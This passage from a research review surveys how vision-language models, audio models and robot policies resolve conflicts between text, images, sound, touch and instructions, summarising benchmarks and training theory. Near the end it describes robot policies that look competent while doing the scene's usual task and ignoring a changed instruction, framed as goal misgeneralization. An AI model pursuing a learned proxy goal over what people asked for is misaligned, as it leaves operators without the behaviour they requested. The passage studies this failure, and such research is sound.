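| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it deserved more, but how far they fell short depends on how one reads the sentence. The first column of figures is based on a literal reading of "between 0.4 and 0.6", in which every position inside the range is equally likely and none outside it is possible. The second uses the reliability formula, which treats 0.5 as the most likely position and allows some chance that the marker lies outside the range. The literal reading is closer to what the words mean, and by that standard even the best model adjusted too little. The prompt told the models to combine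 the sources, but five of them were also tested without that instruction and had slopes between 0.21 and 0.71.

An average weight can also be misleading about single trials. Between 39% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. Suppose the marker is at 0.50 and the midpoint is 0.60. A model that answered 0.57 every time would have an image weight of 0.3. So would a model that answered 0.60 seven times out of ten and 0.50 the other three, though it would ignore the image on most trials. Many of the weights in this experiment probably came from roughly this second pattern, whereas the human observers shifted gradually between sight and touch.

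Most models gave the image little or no weight when it was hard to interpret. Without the ruler, the image showed the marker but no scale to read it against. Five of the six models then gave the image an average weight between 0.00 and 0.07, whereas an ideal observer would have given it between 0.02 and 0.20. This may not matter much when the image should have so little weight anyway. By the reliability formula, ignoring a cue that should have a weight of 0.2 increases the variance of the estimate by a quarter. The same behaviour would be more dangerous if a hard-to-read image contained the only warning of something serious.

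Other errors came from giving the image too much weight. When the marker was sharp and a sentence gave its exact position, the image added almost nothing, yet Qwen3-VL-32B gave it a weight of 0.70.

Xie and Alanwar's second experiment set the image against background knowledge instead of an explicit statement. They recoloured objects in photographs, making bananas purple and stop signs green, for example, and then asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" The word "banana" suggests yellow without saying so. On the sharpest, most colourful images, the models reported the colour actually shown 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by only 4 to 9 percentage points. As the researchers reduced the colour in the photographs, the name gained influence relative to the image in five of the six models.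 A single suggestive noun is weak evidence compared with a sentence that states the answer, so this result fits the account in which models usually follow the stronger source.

### Models that can see the contradiction

A model that follows false text may have been unable to read the image. Researchers can check this by asking the same model about the image separately. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers without writing out any reasoning, and five general-purpose vision-language models. Seven of the decision models are based on those five. The tasks included finding defects in manufactured goods, judging whether a robot had finished its job and classifying documents. The researchers added a short false claim about something visible in the image.

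On a subset of 456 items, the researchers also turned each false claim into a separate yes-or-no question. The decision models rejected 86% of the claims when asked about them this way, but gave the wrong answer on 26% of the tasks that included them. The general-purpose models rejected 83% and were wrong on 42% of the tasks. Some of these errors might have happened without the claims. The full benchmark gives a better measure of the harm because the researchers looked only at answers that had been right before they added anything. False claims turned 19% of the decision models' right answers into wrong ones, and 33% of the general-purpose models'.

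The researchers then told the decision models to consult the image first, which lowered their error rate from 26% to 20%. Where a model had rejected the claim when asked separately, the rate fell from 22% to 15%. Where it had accepted the claim, the rate fell only from 55% to 52%. This pattern supports the distinction between perception and use, because a reminder can help a model use what it has perceived but can't improve its perception.

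False claims misled the decision models much more often in some tasks than in others. When a model's original answer was correct, it switched to the answer the claim supported in 43% of defect inspections but only 8% of document classifications. The image evidence was probably weaker in the inspections, because a small scratch is harder to see than the layout of an invoice.

The influence of text also depended on its stated source. In another part of the benchmark, the researchers added a wrong conclusion and varied the source they attributed it to. Among questions the decision models had originally answered correctly, the wrong conclusion misled them on 13% when attributed to "a previous system", 17% when attributed to a user and 29% when attributed to a software tool. The image was enough to settle the question in these tests, although some extra trust in tools may be reasonable, since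 a measuring tool is often more accurate than a person's opinion.

The decision model d1-3B resisted false text better than Qwen3.5-4B but made less use of correct text. When a tool's conclusion was correct, Qwen3.5-4B used it to fix 92% of its own errors, but when the tool was wrong, it abandoned 77% of its right answers. For d1-3B, the figures were 28% and 10%. A test that includes only false text would rank d1-3B far ahead without showing that it also ignored most of the useful corrections.

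In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge from a speaker's words, voice and face whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative. In some cases, the words pointed to the wrong answer and the voice or face pointed to the right one. With all three inputs, the model was right on 17% to 59% of these cases, depending on the dataset. Without the text, the same model was right on 63% to 87%.

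Removing the text was bound to help somewhat, since the researchers had selected cases where the text was misleading. The result doesn't mean that the model would do better without text in general, as it was right 90% to 98% of the time when all the inputs agreed. But it could evidently get the right answer from the voice and face, and it no longer did so when the words were added.

The same researchers collected 620 video clips in which the words mislead, as when a speaker says sarcastically that there is nowhere they would rather be. Off-the-shelf models that could watch or hear the clips solved at most 33% of them. For three vision-language models, adding the transcript to a silent video lowered accuracy by 46 to 53 percentage points. The selection again exaggerates the failure, because a clip qualified only if most models in a text-only panel had misread its transcript.

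This selection also means that reversing a text-only model's answers solves 94% of the clips without any sound or picture, so even an excellent score would not prove that a model had used the speaker's facial expression. Wang and colleagues therefore added 280 clips in which the words are right and the expression or gesture is misleading, and reversing the answers solves less than 1% of these.

### Voices and other sounds

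A speech recording carries both words and voice, and the two can conflict. Xie and Alanwar describe VoxParadox, a test with 2,000 artificial clips. In one clip, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult", and in another, three overlapping voices say that only one person is speaking. The questions are about the sound, so the voice is decisive. Twelve models gave the answer supported by the voice between 6% and 31% of the time, and the answer supported by the words 64% of the time.

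VoxParadox found two points at which models failed to preserve or use information about the voice. The first was in the audio encoders, which had been trained to recognise speech. Their deeper layers suppressed pitch, volume and the speaker's identity, which matter little for transcribing words. In the four-place scheme, this is a failure to represent the cue. The second was in the language model, where a probe could read some of the information but the answer still followed the words. Changing only how a model weighs its inputs would fix the second failure but not the first.

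Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *C3PO*, built more than 3,300 test items that mix video, sound, still images and text. Some require a model to combine clues from several inputs, and others contain a deliberate contradiction. People answered 89% correctly. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73%, and the best open model scored 44%. Gemini may have had an advantage, because an earlier version of it wrote the questions.

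In the researchers' analysis of ten models, between 86% and 95% of the errors came from following one modality and ignoring the others. Such a high share is not very surprising, because when a question has one truthful source and one misleading one, most wrong answers will match the misleading source.

The neglected modality changed with the type of question. In one type, a narrator confidently blames a visible event on the wrong cause, and the model has to trust the video over the narration. The ten models averaged 5.5% on these questions. They averaged 61.6% on another type, where the audio includes a disclaimer that something on screen is only illustrative, and a still image can serve as a tie-breaker. Both types include misleading sound, so a simple preference for one modality can't explain the difference. The models did far better when they were told in words which source to discount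 than when they had to work it out from the events.

### The effect of order

An ideal observer adds up the evidence, so the order in which it arrives doesn't matter. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for models. They gave three vision models an image and three speech models a recording, along with a description that contradicted it. They told the models to answer from the image or recording, and varied only whether it came just before or just after the description.

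All six models followed the attachment more often when it came last, by 10 to 28 percentage points across two datasets each. On one set of photographs, Idefics3 gave the answer that matched the image 67% of the time when the image came first and 95% when it came last. Given the attachments alone, the models were between 88% and 99% accurate. The order made little difference when the text was irrelevant instead of contradictory, so the effect depends on the conflict. Telling the vision models to prioritise the image did not remove the effect.

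*Words or Vision* had reported the opposite for one model, which followed the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues repeated that test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and got the same result, but they noticed that the task instructions had moved along with the text. They then kept the instructions at the start and changed only the order of the evidence. On the same 807 questions, moving the image last lowered the share of image answers by 29 points in the original design, but raised it by 10 points when the instructions stayed at the start.

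Barua and colleagues always placed the image before the text when measuring their weights, and the order experiment suggests that this favours the text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the only one of their models with a consistent lean towards text, was also one of the models that followed the image more when the image came last. Its lean might shrink or disappear if the order were reversed. The fitted weights therefore reflect the prompt layout as well as the model.

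### The effect of the task

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) compared two kinds of conflict in six models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. In the first, a picture of one arithmetic problem appeared beside the text of another, and the model's answer showed which problem it had solved. In the second, a chart and a written report gave different answers to the same question. They made either the image or the text progressively harder to read and measured how far the model shifted towards the unaltered source.

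On arithmetic, five of the six models moved further when the text was degraded, but on the charts all six moved further when the image was degraded. Replacing each chart with a picture of a table containing the same numbers didn't change the direction of the effect, so bars and axes don't explain it. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also showed the chart result in their written answers.

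One way to interpret this is through Barua and colleagues' rule, under which degrading a source moves the score by the source's weight times the evidence it has lost. A larger movement could therefore mean a larger weight or a greater loss of evidence. Blur might do more damage to a chart, where the answer depends on small labels, than to a problem printed in large type. Ghosh and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring how much each kind of degradation lowered accuracy when the model had only that source, and the reversal remained. But accuracy is a coarse measure of evidence, since a model can become much less sure of an answer before it gets the answer wrong. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including that the report states its figure directly, while the arithmetic conflicts involve two separate problems and no disagreement about a fact. The experiment shows that the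 balance between image and text depends on the task, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Fixed preference or weighing of evidence?

The additive rule allows for both a fixed preference for text and weighting by evidence, and neither alone fits these results. A fixed preference for text would have produced slopes of zero in the ruler experiment, and models would have kept following passages whose words were random. If models weighted inputs purely by evidence, the order of the inputs would not matter and models would not copy the midpoint of a range so often. Models usually follow the text in these experiments because it usually states the answer plainly. The weights, which vary with the model and probably with the layout of the prompt, can increase or reduce this advantage.

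The rule may also explain how a model can reject a claim and then act on it. When someone asks whether a claim is true, the model treats the claim only as something to check, so little counts against the image. When the same claim appears as background to another task, the model treats it as evidence, and it can outweigh the image. The same weights could therefore produce both responses. This is a conjecture, because *MM-SystemOneBias* doesn't measure how strongly each source moved the models on its own.

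Even if that explanation is right, the behaviour is still a failure when the cue is decisive. A legible photograph of a green traffic light should settle what colour the light is, whatever the caption says. In the worked example, the image contributed about half as much to the score as the text, although the image had the larger weight. The main problem was that the model drew too little certainty from the image or too much from the sentence. A moderate increase in the image's weight would not have changed the answer.

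The advantage of text may also be limited to tasks where the answer is written down. When Xie and Alanwar tested robot policies with similar conflicts, the policies often followed another cue instead of the written instruction.

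## Tests that change a robot's instruction or scene

### How a robot policy learns its tasks

Most robot policies learn by imitation. A person steers a robot arm through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Each recording has a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove". Training adjusts the policy until it can predict the person's next movements from the images and the instruction. Most of the policies discussed here began as vision-language models, so they could interpret pictures and sentences before they learned to move an arm.

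This training rewards a policy only for matching the demonstrations. If the scene alone is enough to predict what the person did, a policy can match the demonstrations without using the instruction, and its training score won't show this.

Researchers often test policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects, divided into four suites of ten. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so a policy can tell which one to do only from the instruction. In LIBERO-Object, the arm must put a named item, such as a bottle of salad dressing, in a basket. Each target comes with its own arrangement of other items, so a policy can work out the target from the layout. The tasks in LIBERO-Spatial share one goal and differ only in where the objects start, and those in LIBERO-Long have two steps.

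### Reaching for a missing object

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO tests policies with the same instructions, objects and goals as in training. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy could therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

The researchers altered a task in which a robot arm has to put salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual place. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm still went for the salad dressing.

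These examples come from one task, and the researchers don't report how often each happened. The policy apparently followed the familiar layout of the scene. It ignored the missing bottle, a decisive visual cue, as well as the instruction, which suggests that sight did not simply override language. In the full benchmark, policies that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks mostly scored near zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. However, π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, still succeeded 38% of the time on LIBERO-Goal after the objects had moved.

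*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change. Modest changes to the camera angle or the arm's starting pose could lower success from 95% to below 30%. The table gives success rates, in percent, for two of the policies.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 |
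| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1 | 70.4 |

A policy's success can drop sharply in this table without the policy having ignored anything. For example, a new camera angle leaves the task unchanged, so a policy that fails because of it is too sensitive to the angle. If success stays stable after the instruction is reworded, the policy may have understood both versions or used neither. Rewording lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest of the seven drops.

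Fei and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept almost all of its success on LIBERO-Object. When they asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to fetch the original item. But the original OpenVLA's success fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the researchers changed only the wording of its instructions. Their conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is therefore too strong, at least for that model.

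### Swapping the instruction

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the scene's original task 78.6% of the time. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Inability to do the new tasks doesn't fully explain these failures, because in one suite, removing the original task's object doubled the policies' average success on the new tasks, from 20% to 40%.

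Xie and Alanwar used this design to test whether a policy's tendency to follow an instruction depends on how much the instruction adds to what the scene already reveals. They started each episode from a fixed arrangement of objects and gave the policy the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene. They also degraded the instruction in steps, from the original sentence to a paraphrase, a few key words, gibberish and finally a blank. They checked the final state of each episode against the goals of all the tasks to see whether the policy had done the instructed task, the scene's usual task or neither.

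On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of the swapped episodes, whether it received the original sentence or a paraphrase. It succeeded in 74% when given only the key words, and in 10% to 13% when given gibberish or a blank instruction. A policy that always did the same one of the ten tasks would succeed about that often, and OpenVLA-OFT did fall back on a default task, such as turning on the stove.

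On LIBERO-Object, the same kind of policy completed the instructed task in 0% to 1% of episodes with swapped instructions, even when the instruction was a clear sentence naming another item in view. It did the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of them. Each of these policies was trained on one suite, so Xie and Alanwar also tested a policy trained on all four. That policy followed 98% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal but none on LIBERO-Object.

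This helps reconcile the two benchmarks' results. The gibberish example in *LIBERO-PRO* comes from LIBERO-Object, where the layout identifies the task, so the policy can do it without the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* covers all four suites, including LIBERO-Goal, where a policy can't do the right task without reading the instruction. Averaging over suites therefore makes policies seem moderately sensitive to language, although they may depend on it entirely in some scenes and hardly at all in others.

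In the LIBERO-Goal test that produced the 97% figure, the policy had practised each swapped instruction in the same scene. The result shows that it could choose among ten learned tasks, but not that it would understand a new request.

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 behaved like OpenVLA-OFT and also obeyed 97% of swapped instructions. On LIBERO-Object, it did the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The instruction still influenced it, but the conflict often left it unable to complete any task. Both policies had learned from scenes that made the instruction redundant, so the difference in their behaviour must come from something else in how they were built or trained. Visual cues that predict the task don't always determine what a policy does. Xie and Alanwar found that one policy never learned to use a coloured tag that identified the task in every training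 image.

### Training a policy without instructions

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that received only camera images and never an instruction, then tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the images were usually enough to identify the task.

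Like the result from the text-only model that beat radiologists, this one shows how well a policy can do without a cue, but not whether policies that receive the cue ignore it. Fang and colleagues came closer to measuring whether policies use their instructions. They took released policies that had been trained with instructions and removed the instructions only at test time. The table shows both studies' success rates without instructions, in percent.

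| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without instructions (Lian and colleagues) | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed (Fang and colleagues) | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, instruction removed (Fang and colleagues) | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, instruction removed (Fang and colleagues) | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

With instructions, all four policies scored at least 85% on every suite. Without them, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as a policy trained without any, which suggests that it had learned not to rely on instructions where the images were enough. Without instructions, π0 lost most of its success on all four suites. The first row shows that the images were enough for three of the suites, so π0 must have learned to depend on instructions it didn't strictly need.

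In another test, Lian and colleagues trained policies on recordings of physical robots in varied settings and tested them in simulated scenes that looked different. Their policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while a comparable policy with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time. In training, the policy without instructions had an error of 0.13, against 0.08 for a policy with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable, though the first is more than 50% larger. Still, it would have been hard to predict from that gap that the policy would fail almost completely without the familiar backgrounds.

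### Is the instruction represented but unused?

A policy that fetches the wrong item after its instruction changes may have missed the change, or registered it without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two "world-action" models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. When the instruction named a different item in a LIBERO-Object scene, the policies went for the original item in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the newly requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%.

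The policies seldom switched tasks when given a valid new instruction, but language still affected their behaviour. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, π0.5's success at its usual task fell from 98% to 65%, and GR00T's from 98.5% to 53%.

The researchers then trained probes on the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T, and the probes identified the newly requested item almost perfectly. This rules out the explanation that the policy loses the item's name altogether. However, the probes read the parts of the network that represent the words of the instruction, where the name would be expected to appear. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the name reaches, in a usable form, the part of the network that produces movements.

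Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to the movements. For π0.5, the instruction accounted for 26% to 28% of the measured contribution on LIBERO. The instruction could still have a large effect, because one word can be enough to specify a target. In one example, when they changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the policy's attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. In the four-place scheme, this looks like a cue that was represented but outweighed, though the researchers don't claim to have found the cause.

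### When the instruction overrides sight

The opposite failure also occurs. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. They first swapped the positions of the requested item and another item, leaving the instruction unchanged. Five of the policies almost always closed the gripper at the requested item's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved item in 42 of 200 episodes.

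A policy could return to the old place because of the scene or because of the instruction. To separate the two, the researchers restored the original scene and asked for a different item. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to where the scene's usual target stood, as if the instruction had not changed. The other three (π0, a variant called π0-FAST, and π0.5) mostly went to where the newly requested item had stood in its own training scenes. The instruction strongly affected these three policies, but it triggered a memorised location that outweighed the sight of the item itself.

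In π0.5, the instruction can affect movement by two routes. The part of the network that produces movements can use the words directly. It can also use the image after the network has matched the words to it, which in effect labels the relevant part of the image as the butter or the soup. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time and repeated the test with moved items, using a stricter count. By that count, the unaltered policy reached the item in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route lowered this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

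This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the network and observed the effect on the arm. It shows that π0.5 uses what it sees to find the item, and that the direct route pulls it towards the item's old place. Blocking the direct route hardly mattered in the original scenes, where the policy still reached the item in 199 of 200 episodes. Memory and sight pointed to the same place in those scenes, so a standard test could not have revealed the conflict. Even with the direct route blocked, the policy missed most of the moved items, so the memorised place explains only part of the failure.

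This behaviour could also explain why π0.5 so often completed neither task in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. If it went to where the requested item usually stood, it might have found another item there, or nothing. Xie and Alanwar didn't test this, and the studies of π0.5 disagree. Jiang and colleagues found that it mostly went for the scene's original target. The three teams chose different pairs of tasks and counted different things: completed tasks, first grasps or committed attempts. They may also have used different versions of the policy. All three found that π0.5 often failed to fetch the requested item from a familiar scene, but how often it made each kind of error depends on the test.

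Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, show how a policy can come to link objects with places. They trained SmolVLA, a small policy, to grasp one of five objects on a simulated table. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training, and the researchers held out the other two for testing. The test therefore used familiar objects and regions in new pairings, a clear case of compositionally out-of-distribution input.

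On familiar pairings, the arm always ended up within 5 centimetres of the requested object and held it 44% of the time. On new pairings, it ended up that close 2% of the time and never held the requested object. It still grasped an object in 31% of these trials, compared with 57% on familiar pairings. The policy kept much of its skill at grasping but lost almost all of its ability to choose the target.

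### Touch, force and sound

Some tasks depend on cues that cameras can't supply. A robot turning a key in a hidden lock has to feel when the key reaches the end, and one looking for a rattling box has to listen. Several groups have added sensors to pick up such cues and found that policies made little use of them.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TacInno*, tested policies that receive readings from touch sensors on the gripper. During simulated lifting tasks, they replaced these readings with a fixed signal meaning "no contact". A policy called FTP-1, which normally lifted a can 94% of the time, lost only 15% of its successes. It did better at lifting a bottle with the fixed signal than with normal readings, though this comparison used only 25 trials. Li and colleagues attribute the neglect of touch to redundancy. When a gripper closes on an object, its soft fingertips deform, and a policy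 that can see the gripper and knows its own movements can predict most of that deformation.

The team's own policy, trained to predict what touch adds to sight, fell from 88% to 0% on the can. They take this as evidence that it relies on touch. But a "no contact" signal is false once the gripper is holding something, so the test creates a cue conflict rather than just removing an input. A policy that fails whenever its touch sensor wrongly reports no contact isn't weighing the cues well either, because the camera shows the can in the gripper.

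Some policies do use touch. In *FELT* (2026), a policy trained with touch succeeded less often on all four tasks when zeros replaced its touch readings. On a tube-insertion task, for example, its success rate fell from 55% to 20%, while a policy trained without touch succeeded 40% of the time. How much touch matters also depends on the cameras. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that touch raised the success rate of OpenAI's general-purpose model by 17.5 points on one benchmark. On another, which gave the model more camera views, touch added only 1.2 points, so ignoring it would have made little difference.

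The best evidence on force comes from physical robots. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a plug and using a key in a hidden lock. Without force readings, the model π0.5 succeeded in 39.0% of trials. With two existing methods of adding force readings, the success rates were 40.5% and 37.5%, so the readings brought almost no overall benefit. One method did help with the key task, raising success from 15.0% to 42.5%.

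Ignoring force was only part of the problem. The researchers first raised π0.5's success to 56.0% by changing its training to improve small, precise movements, without using force readings. Adding force in a new way then raised it to 66.0%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from better control, which an investigator looking only for a neglected sense would have missed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who also worked with physical arms, explain in *FACTR* that force is easy to neglect because the readings stay near zero until the arm touches something, so they give the policy very little information for much of each demonstration.

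Many robot policies plan a short series of movements and carry it out before they take in new information. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) points out that a sound can begin and end within that interval. A robot with a working microphone could then miss a brief shout of "stop". Giving sound more weight would not help, because the policy never receives the shout.

A policy can also receive a sound without learning how to respond to it. *Listen Before Act* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that demonstrations with different sounds often share most of their movements and differ only when the robot must decide what to do. A policy may learn the shared movements well without learning when a sound should change them. The paper's simulated tasks avoid the redundancy that makes touch hard to test. In one, three boxes look identical and only the target rattles when the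 robot shakes it, so a policy that ignores sound can find the target only by chance.

### How far the simulation results carry over

Most of these experiments were simulated, but Jiang and colleagues repeated their test with physical robots and found almost the same behaviour. When they asked for a different item in six real scenes, π0.5 went for the original item in 80.8% of trials, compared with 86.5% in simulation. GR00T did so in 94.2% of real trials and 96.5% of simulated ones. Artificial images and simulated physics are therefore unlikely to explain why policies ignore a changed instruction.

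The touch results carried over less well from simulation to a physical robot. When Li and colleagues replaced the touch readings of their own policy, its success at lifting a can fell to 0% in simulation, but only from 74% to 46% on the physical robot. The two versions of the task may not be equally hard, but the simulated result would have been a poor estimate of how much the physical robot depended on touch.

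Even a faithful simulation could not show how often deployed robots ignore instructions, because that depends on their training data. Lian and colleagues say that people usually collect demonstrations by repeating one task in a fixed scene, as in LIBERO-Object. A robot trained that way may work reliably until someone asks it to do a different task in the same scene. A robot trained on many tasks in each scene would be closer to the policies in LIBERO-Goal, which followed nearly every instruction they had been trained on.

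These robots can look competent when they fail, like the driverless cars that moved off smoothly when they should have stayed still. When Jiang and colleagues asked their GR00T robot to do something else, it still completed the original task in 90.8% of real-world trials. This fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, because fetching the scene's usual item had coincided with following the instruction throughout training.

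## Why training leaves a usable cue unused

Robot policies can match their demonstrations without using the instruction because training doesn't check which cues a model used. When two cues always lead to the same answer, a model can reach the lowest possible error with either.

### When one cue predicts the other

In the invented example below, a policy learns from three demonstrations. It could learn to fetch the item the instruction names, or to fetch the item that usually goes with the layout of the objects.

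| Case | Layout | Instruction | Item the person fetched | Rule 1: follow the instruction | Rule 2: follow the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A | "Fetch the soup" | Soup | Soup | Soup |
| Training | B | "Fetch the butter" | Butter | Butter | Butter |
| Training | C | "Fetch the milk" | Milk | Milk | Milk |
| New | A | "Fetch the butter" | – | Butter | Soup |

Both rules fit all the training cases, so a thousand more demonstrations of the same three kinds would not separate them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two versions of a network can do equally well on the training data but differ on new data. Which version training produces depends on what that kind of network learns most easily and on chance, such as its random starting values.

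Lian and colleagues express the same idea in terms of information. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the image is known. The right side, H(ℓ | v), is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, and the instruction can't add more information than this. If ten instructions are equally likely in the same scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If each layout always comes with the same instruction, as in LIBERO-Object, the limit is zero. The limit can be low even when the data include exceptions, such as 0.29 bits for a scene that comes with a second instruction in one of every 20 demonstrations.

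This explains why policies trained on images alone did well wherever the scene determined the task and failed on LIBERO-Goal. But the formula describes the training data, not the model, so it doesn't support Lian and colleagues' further claim that when the limit is zero, a model can't learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. Rule 1 in the table depends entirely on the instruction and fits the data perfectly. The policy π0 lost most of its success without instructions, even on suites where the images were enough.

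A policy that uses the instruction in the table likewise doesn't need the layout to choose an item, though it still needs the image to move its arm. Redundancy therefore explains why training allows a policy to ignore one of the two cues, but not which one.

### Modality competition

The first steps of training can determine which cue a network learns. Huang, Lin and colleagues proved this in *Modality Competition* (2022) for a simple network that sorts examples into classes using two modalities, such as a picture and a written description. Each modality has its own encoder, a single layer of artificial neurons, and the network adds the encoders' outputs to score each class. In most examples, either modality is enough to identify the class. In a small share, one modality is "insufficient", meaning that its signal for the right class is weaker than its signals for wrong ones.

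Training has two phases. At the start, both encoders have small random weights, and for each class one of them happens to have an advantage. Let Γ be the strength of an encoder's best response to a class. Each training step changes it by roughly:

Γ(new) ≈ Γ(old) + ηA × Γ(old)^(q−1)

Here η is the training step size, A is roughly constant, and q is at least 3. With q = 3, a response that is twice as strong grows four times as fast. Suppose two responses start at 0.011 and 0.010 and grow under otherwise identical conditions. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached about 0.1, so the first has gone from being 10% larger to about ten times as large.

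The second phase begins when the leading modality is enough to classify the training examples. Gradient descent, the training method, makes smaller changes as the error shrinks, so the other modality's encoder learns little from then on. In the proof, that encoder stays close to its random starting state until training is nearly complete.

The modality with the stronger signal is more likely to win this competition, but the random starting weights always give the weaker one some chance. The outcome can also differ between classes. Huang and colleagues trained a network to classify items by image and text, then tested its image encoder alone. The encoder's accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric", that an image-only network had partly learned to recognise.

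Unlike the redundancy argument, this result applies to a modality that would have been useful. The network's error on new examples is approximately:

error ≈ p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

Each μ is the share of examples in which a modality is insufficient, and each p is the probability that the modality wins. Suppose, using invented figures, that text is insufficient in 2% of examples and images in 6%, and that text wins 70% of the time. The network's error is about 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%. A network trained only on text would have an error of about 2%, so adding images increases the error. If the two kinds of insufficiency are independent, they occur together in only 0.12% of examples, so a network that used both modalities well could do far better. These networks can't be told apart by their training error, because it is zero for all of them.

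The proof relies on assumptions that most current models don't meet. Its encoders have one layer, start from small random weights and interact only when the network adds their outputs. Vision-language models have many layers in which text and images interact, and developers usually build them from extensively pretrained parts. The theorem also guarantees only that the losing encoder, tested alone, is wrong on at least 1/K of examples when there are K classes, which would be true if it failed on just one class. For larger models, the theorem suggests a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates.

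*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a network that judges a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face. In a representative training run, the error for text fell quickly, while the errors for voice and face hardly changed. The combined model's error followed the text error. Competition between the inputs would produce this pattern, but text was also the most informative input. Similar networks were 74% accurate with text and video and 55% accurate with audio and video. The errors for voice and face may therefore have stayed flat partly because those inputs had little to contribute.

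### Why an early lead can last

Researchers often study this process in deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by several layers of weights. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, explain why the layers matter. In their model, a network with one layer learns about each input independently. With two layers, the inputs share weights, so what the network learns about one affects the other. The strength of an association in a two-layer network grows as:

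a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here s is the association's final strength, a₀ is its starting strength, t is time and τ sets the speed of learning. Suppose one modality has an association of final strength 3, another has one of final strength 1, and both start at 0.001. When the first has reached 95% of its final strength, the second has reached less than 4% of its own, so for a while the network in effect uses only the first modality.

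Zhang, Latham and Saxe analysed these single-modality phases in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2024). According to Kaffeza and colleagues, that analysis shows that a temporary phase can leave a lasting bias, which becomes permanent when the network overfits, meaning that it fits accidental details of its training data. In Kleinman and colleagues' analysis, deep linear networks eventually abandon a poor early solution. The two results are compatible if overfitting prevents this recovery.

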